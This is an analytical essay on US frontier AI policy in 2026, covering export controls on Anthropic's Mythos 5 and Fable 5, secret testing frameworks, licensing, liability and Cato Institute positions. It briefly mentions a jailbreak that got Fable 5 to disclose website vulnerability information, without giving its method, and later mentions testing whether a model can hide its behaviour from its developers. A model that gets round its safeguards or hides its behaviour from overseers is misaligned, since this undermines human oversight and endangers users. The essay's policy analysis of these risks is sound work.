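Ten days later the administration used one of those existing powers. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing export restrictions on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a publicly released version of Mythos with extra safeguards. No foreign national could use either model without US approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no practical way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

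The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to provide information about vulnerabilities in websites. The government cited national security, and its concern is easy to understand. If Fable 5's safeguards failed, anyone with an account might get abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to offer the public. An official who believed this would not have wanted to wait months for a formal process, or to publish the details of the jailbreak.

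Critics disputed how serious the flaw was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, said that this kind of information helps defenders far more than attackers. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe.

Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, judged the decision by its process instead. He argued that people should be able to know the rules, adjust their behaviour before officials punish them, and expect officials to stay within their legal powers. He thought the administration had failed the first two tests, because the public heard about the controls from Anthropic and almost nobody had expected them. He also thought its legal authority was doubtful, and asked why other companies with similar models had received no letter. Just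 Security likewise found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The models had been offline for 18 days. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic first had to show officials, over several rounds of negotiation, how its classifiers (programs that screen requests) made Fable refuse dangerous ones. The version that came back had tighter limits and switched to a weaker model more often.

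The evidence doesn't settle whether the controls were the political punishment that Cato had warned about a month earlier. The timing is suspicious because Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. But the administration had a specific technical complaint, and it lifted the controls once Anthropic had answered it. Anthropic also wasn't the only company under pressure, since OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported White House request. Officials published so little that outsiders can't tell whether they acted for security reasons or out of a grudge, which is a problem even if they acted in good faith.

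### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. In September, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that these companies could not photograph or scan the document at an early-August meeting and were largely relying on memory.

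According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models. It has no clear definition of "state of the art". By mid-October, the government had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

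Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. An evaluation gives the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, but nobody can rely on it without knowing who gave it or what they checked. He accepted that officials should withhold anything that would help an attacker, but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

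He is right about the definition, since a company that wasn't at the meetings can't tell whether the framework covers its next model. His larger claim, that the framework fails at its most basic objective, is less convincing because he takes that objective to be public trust, while the executive order is mainly about cyber defence. A secret test can still help a bank fix its software before attackers get the same model.

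### Is informal vetting worse than a licence?

By July, Londoño (2026) was arguing in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that the White House had created a licensing system in disguise, and that the disguise made it "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", though he still called FDA-style approval deeply flawed. The table sets out his comparison.

| | Pre-approval under a statute | White House process, June 2026 |
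|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Technical grounds tied to specific risks | None published |
| Reasons | Public and open to scientific criticism | Verbal evidence, with no expert report |
| Appeal | Formal opportunities to challenge a decision | Private negotiation |
| Available sanctions | Those that Congress has authorised | Any existing power that officials can make fit |
| Oversight | Congress | Little or none |

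The June controls would also fall short on Mark and Scher's four safeguards. Officials had published no standards, and Anthropic had to persuade the government that Fable was safe, whereas under a lawful licence for speech the government would have had to show that it was unsafe. Officials decided fairly quickly to lift the controls, but no known rule required a quick decision.

Londoño overstates his case in places. He writes that a statutory process "guarantees due process", yet in the same article he complains that the FDA can order extra reviews of drugs for political reasons. A statute makes abuse harder to hide but doesn't guarantee due process. He also writes that other branches have no way to question the White House's decisions, although a court had already blocked the Pentagon's sanctions. His point is stronger for export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts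 most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that is much harder to win.

He concludes from the episode that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic says it cooperated with the government on testing. If so, cooperating didn't protect it, which is a worse lesson for other companies than the one he draws.

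Whether informal vetting is worse overall also depends on how often officials use it. If a statute gave them 30 days to review each model and covered ten models a year, developers would lose a combined 300 days of sales a year. Anthropic lost 36 days to the June controls, counting both models. But a company can plan around a 30-day review and warn its customers, which it can't do when a letter arrives on a Friday without notice. Informal vetting probably delays the industry less in years when officials rarely use it, but it gives a hostile administration more freedom to choose its target.

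### Does the episode call for a federal law?

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something* for the Institute for Law & AI, sees the same events as a reason to pass a federal framework urgently. Whether the controls were wise depends on how serious the flaw was. Even if they were justified, Bullock argues, the government had to improvise with powers that nobody had designed for frontier AI, and the company got no due process. Bullock adds that the government can't build technical expertise in a few months, so it should start before the next emergency.

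Cato's scholars agree with some of this, though they oppose licensing. Londoño wrote that the episode made it more urgent for Congress to set up a regime with statutory limits, and Frazier also called for legislation. Congress was already considering such a regime in the Great American AI Act. The remaining disagreement is about whether the law should let officials stop a release. Anthropic objected to the June controls but said the law should allow officials to do so through a transparent and fair process. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would allow it in extraordinary situations.

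The episode supports Cato's warning about officials, but it is a weak argument for simply leaving licensing out of the law, because the government took two models off the market in June without a licensing statute. Congress could give companies more protection by writing down when officials may stop a model and making them prove their case. The emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act, with its written findings, time limits, hearings and access to the courts, comes close to the four safeguards.

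Such a law would help only if officials had to use it. If Congress passed a careful approval process but left export controls as they are, an official who couldn't meet the new standard could send another letter like Lutnick's. In his June proposal, Inserra addresses this gap by asking Congress to restrict all the executive powers a president could turn against AI developers, including export controls, tariffs and emergency declarations. Supporters of licensing have as much reason to want those limits as Cato does, because otherwise the White House could bypass the regulator they want to create.

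Londoño (2026) returned to the subject on 20 October in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, But What About the Government?*, arguing that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk, and that guardrails on government are as urgent as those on the companies. On the same day, Frazier (2026) warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers calling for AI kill switches had not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified.

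## What would Cato rely on instead?

Jennifer Huddleston set out an alternative to licensing in November 2023, two months after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework. In *What Might Good AI Policy Look Like?*, a post for the Cato Institute, she proposed four principles:

- review the laws that already apply to AI before writing new ones, and loosen those that block useful products
- prevent a patchwork of different state and local rules
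- teach people to understand AI and judge what they see, instead of regulating misinformation and deepfakes
- limit the government's own use of AI where it threatens civil liberties, and encourage it elsewhere

The case against licensing depends mostly on the first principle. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so Huddleston would have the government prosecute the person rather than regulate the tool. Officials would first determine what existing law covers, and Congress would then look for significant harms it misses. She also suggested sandboxes, in which companies in heavily regulated fields such as health care can test products under relaxed rules.

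She modeled the second principle on home-sharing laws. Some states stop cities from banning services like Airbnb but let cities keep rules on noise and rubbish. Similarly, Congress could stop states from broadly regulating AI but let them decide how their own agencies use it.

Huddleston still supported all four principles in June 2026. She accepted that specific problems such as cybersecurity might need their own response, but compared predicting AI's course in 2026 to predicting the internet's course in 1996.

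### How existing law handles fraud and faulty devices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate and sue a company that sells an AI lawyer that can't do a lawyer's work. It doesn't need a law that mentions AI, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC used this power against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits. State attorneys general have similar powers. This enforcement comes after customers have paid, and since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling the FTC has often needed a slower procedure to get their money back, but that is probably good enough for a cheap subscription.

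The law handles faulty medical devices differently. Say a hospital buys a program that reads chest scans, and the program misses tumours. The FDA will usually have reviewed the program before the hospital could buy it. Once it is on sale, the manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries, the FDA can order a recall, and patients can sue under state product liability law. So in medicine, "existing law" already includes pre-approval. The FDA's job here is fairly narrow, since checking whether a program finds tumours is far easier than checking whether a general-purpose model is safe. That supports Huddleston's view that the law should deal with particular uses of AI.

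Government approval can also take away a victim's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a high-risk device blocks most state lawsuits over its design. In August 2026, Londoño asked whether an AI developer that makes a false safety claim is still liable if the government clears the model, but he left the question open. A voluntary test probably wouldn't block a lawsuit, because no statute gives it that effect. But a licensing law could, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for that protection.

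The FTC has already used its general powers to investigate frontier AI companies, without Congress passing an AI statute to make this possible. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). But the FTC must connect a safety failure to an unfair or deceptive practice, and some dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory may not qualify as either.

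Powers this general can also worry people who prefer them to new laws. In July the FTC proposed a separate policy under which a company might be deceiving users if it steered a model's answers away from what they expect, for instance for political reasons. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) objected in a public comment. They did not object to traditional cases, in which a company hides fees, charges people without consent or claims a health benefit it can't prove. But they argued that nobody can measure whether a chatbot is "truth-seeking", so the FTC would end up judging opinions. They pointed out that the relaunched Fable 5 would seem to violate the policy because it passes risky questions to a weaker model, a safeguard Anthropic had added to satisfy another part of the government.

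Cato's objection is a good one, but it also counts against relying on existing law, as do the June export controls, because old, broadly worded statutes give officials a lot of discretion.

### Harms too large for a lawsuit

Cato's approach relies heavily on liability, a company's duty to pay for the harm it causes. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that the threat of damages gives companies a reason to find and fix dangers before release. Courts also rule on injuries that have already happened, so they don't have to predict every possible use of a model.

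In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell showed that liability works well when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, can pay for the harm they cause, and expect their victims to sue. Frontier developers know their models better than officials do. But in a catastrophe, they might be unable to pay, and the victims might be unable to prove who was responsible.

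Suppose a company has $50 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model causes $1 trillion in damage. A safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve that chance.

| | For society | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Yearly saving from the safeguard | $500 million | $25 million |

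Society would gain five times what the safeguard costs, but the company would gain only a quarter of what it costs, so the fear of lawsuits alone won't make the company buy it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Its managers may buy the safeguard anyway, because they care about their reputation or don't want to cause a disaster, but then those motives, rather than liability, protect the public.

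Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but only up to what insurers can pay. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a paper for the Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis (2026) argues that the losses from one failure could exceed what any insurer can cover. Tsalidis wants strict liability for catastrophic harm, which would make developers pay even if they had been careful. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, but a bankrupt company would have no more money to pay them. In October, the Washington Post published a letter by Londoño on who should pay, *Who Should Be Held Liable When AI Causes Harm?* (2026).

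Evidence is another difficulty for liability, because the developer holds the test results and internal logs, and the government classifies its own tests of hacking ability. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls liability on its own inadequate and in some ways perverse, given how much society relies on developers to discover the risks. A company that looks hard for dangers and records them creates evidence that can be used to sue it, which could discourage it from looking. Ramakrishnan wants officials or neutral outside experts to make sure that developers investigate properly. That would mean oversight before any harm occurs, but not necessarily a licence.

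Some remedies would also come too late regardless of the evidence, because a court can't reverse a pandemic or recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, Huddleston (2026) answered such fears in September by arguing that people have found better solutions, which balance the risks without shutting down innovation. This is a reasonable reply to demands for a halt, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's request that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pause AI. Londoño (2026) called that pause the wrong solution in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*. Huddleston's argument is a much weaker reply to licensing, because licences were among the solutions governments found for nuclear reactors and airliners.

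Frazier concedes more in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), where he describes the cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks of frontier models as real, and existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate them. If he is right, Huddleston's first principle is hard to apply to frontier models, since officials can't find the gaps in existing law without first understanding the risks.

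### A regulator without licences

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, agrees with Cato about licensing but not about a new agency. In *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* (2023), written for the Brookings Institution, he argued that licensing would strengthen the companies already in the lead. He wanted a new federal agency to identify risks, develop codes of conduct with the industry and enforce them. He doubted that agencies and procedures from the industrial era could keep up with AI.

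Cato would reply with Huddleston's point that no single agency could understand every use of AI. That seems right for loans and chest scans, where banking regulators and the FDA know far more than a new office would, but wrong for a model's general abilities. Somebody has to be able to test whether a model can break into a power grid or hide its behaviour from its developers, and those abilities aren't specific to any one industry.

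In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, asked whether the government could carry out four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A licensing office would need agreed standards for a safe model and enough experts to apply them, and they found the government short of both. They also warned that a single AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. Cato could agree with all of this, but the group also recommended incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, so that officials could learn about the risks without a huge staff of their own.

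### What Cato accepted in 2026

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 contained much the same two ideas, and Londoño's primer on it for the Cato Institute was largely favourable. He thought the draft dealt with most safety concerns about advanced models without an overly prescriptive review before release.

Londoño liked the transparency rules because they leave companies free to decide how to handle a risk. Large developers have to explain in writing what could go wrong with their models and what they will do about it, which he compares to making them "show their work". If something goes wrong, regulators can use those documents to judge whether the company was negligent or the accident was unforeseeable. The documents would also help with the evidence problem in lawsuits, since victims could see what the company had promised. They don't help victims collect damages from a company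 that can't pay, and reviewing them after an accident is too late if the harm is irreversible.

Londoño was also positive about CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The draft would raise its budget to $100 million a year, which he thought was well above its expected costs. CAISI could support voluntary testing agreements, compare American models with foreign ones and represent the country when governments negotiate technical standards. He hoped having experts in government would lead to better-considered regulation.

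His view of the auditors was more mixed. He warned that CAISI's scheme for licensing them could suffer from regulatory capture like any other. He still preferred private auditors to government ones, because they make it harder for officials to invent a safety problem to block a company they dislike. The draft also shields licensed auditors from lawsuits over the models they check unless they commit wilful misconduct, so people hurt by an auditor's carelessness would have little recourse. Londoño describes this immunity without objecting to it, which is odd for an approach that relies so much on liability.

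He did object to other parts of the draft. It would require large developers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models, which he wrote would be serious overreach if the access had to be free. He also feared that an official study of open-source models might be a first step towards regulating them.

Londoño's greatest concern was that most of the new system would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. That is an unusual complaint from a libertarian think tank, but the primer appeared soon after the June export controls, and he thought a light, predictable law could help innovation by replacing improvised decisions.

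Cato's scholars have hardly changed their position on licensing developers since 2023, but their position on a federal AI office has changed a lot. In 2023, Huddleston worried about an AI regulator's expertise and reach, and she wanted rules for particular applications. By 2026, Londoño welcomed a well-funded office that would oversee general-purpose models because of their capabilities, as well as duties that apply before anyone has been harmed. He called the transparency regime the first major regulation on AI governance. Cato's scholars could say that none of this departs from 2023, since Huddleston always left room for new rules where existing law had a gap, and the draft doesn't let officials refuse a release. Some of the change may also be a difference of opinion between Huddleston and Londoño.

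### The price is preemption

Cato's support for a federal law depends on what happens to state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The draft would have preempted state rules on developing AI and left the states to regulate its use. Londoño's primer compares this to cars, which the federal government regulates as products while states regulate driving. He doubted the division would work in practice, because if California passed a strict law on the use of AI, a company might find it simpler to follow that law everywhere.

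The draft would still allow ordinary state lawsuits, so the liability that Cato relies on would remain. But it would preempt the country's only frontier safety laws, which is why Bullock judged it harmful on balance, even though he considered its safety rules the best federal proposal so far. The patchwork argument is also weaker than it was in 2023 because the three state laws largely overlap. A company that writes a good safety framework for one could probably reuse most of it for the others.

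In October, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined her own plan, which has six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Two days later, Londoño replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework could benefit consumers and the industry, but only if it replaced state rules with a single standard.

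### Could the industry regulate itself?

Another option is to let a private body do most of the regulating. American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a similar AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report that Lawfare discusses.

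Frazier sees the appeal, since private experts could update their tests about as fast as companies build models. But he doubts that such a body would stay private. Congress let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves in 1934, with the SEC able to step in, then expanded the SEC's control in 1975 after self-regulation had failed in places. A federal appeals court moved in the same direction in 2024, when it found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have similar power over its members. Without close government supervision, it would wield public power without answering to the public, but close supervision would bring back the delays.

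Frazier would split the job among several private evaluators, each specialising in one kind of risk and answering to an agency that already works on it. The federal cybersecurity agency might supervise the evaluators of hacking risks, for example, and the health department those of biological risks. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for every evaluator. Only the government could suspend a release or shut a company out of the market, except that a private body's decision to do so could take effect after a prompt official review. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews and name a court to hear appeals.

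The design is thoughtful, but Frazier doesn't say who would supervise the evaluators for loss of control. No existing agency specialises in that risk, which may be the hardest to test for. His plan also allows more government control than Cato's earlier work would suggest. He discusses streamlined approval for models in particular fields, and he accepts that the government may block a release if it follows a fair procedure. If approval were compulsory, this would be pre-approval with better safeguards. He was more cautious in September, when *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (2026) limited the case for new governance to clear market failures and to legal uncertainty that delays important development.

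Londoño is comfortable with a looser arrangement. In October the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which points towards self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called it a positive step in many ways, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

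A voluntary system can't bind a company that refuses to sign, an objection Just Security made to Trump's voluntary testing order. Inserra has the opposite worry, that voluntary standards will become compulsory. Officials could bring this about without a vote in Congress, for example by refusing to buy from companies that ignore the standards. Some people openly want the standards to become compulsory, though through legislation. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments were never supposed to be permanent and could leave the country with a decade of unenforceable promises. Inserra's fear is therefore realistic, but it is a better argument for writing down the limits of each standard than for having no standards.

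After the November elections, Londoño (2026) predicted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members would push for heavy-handed AI laws. But because President Trump could veto them, Londoño thought Congress had a reason to write a lighter law that still dealt with the main concerns. Cato's scholars do not appear to have published a response to the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act was only two days old on 5 December, but the FRONTIER Act had been public since July, and its emergency power to stop a release goes beyond anything in the draft Londoño praised.
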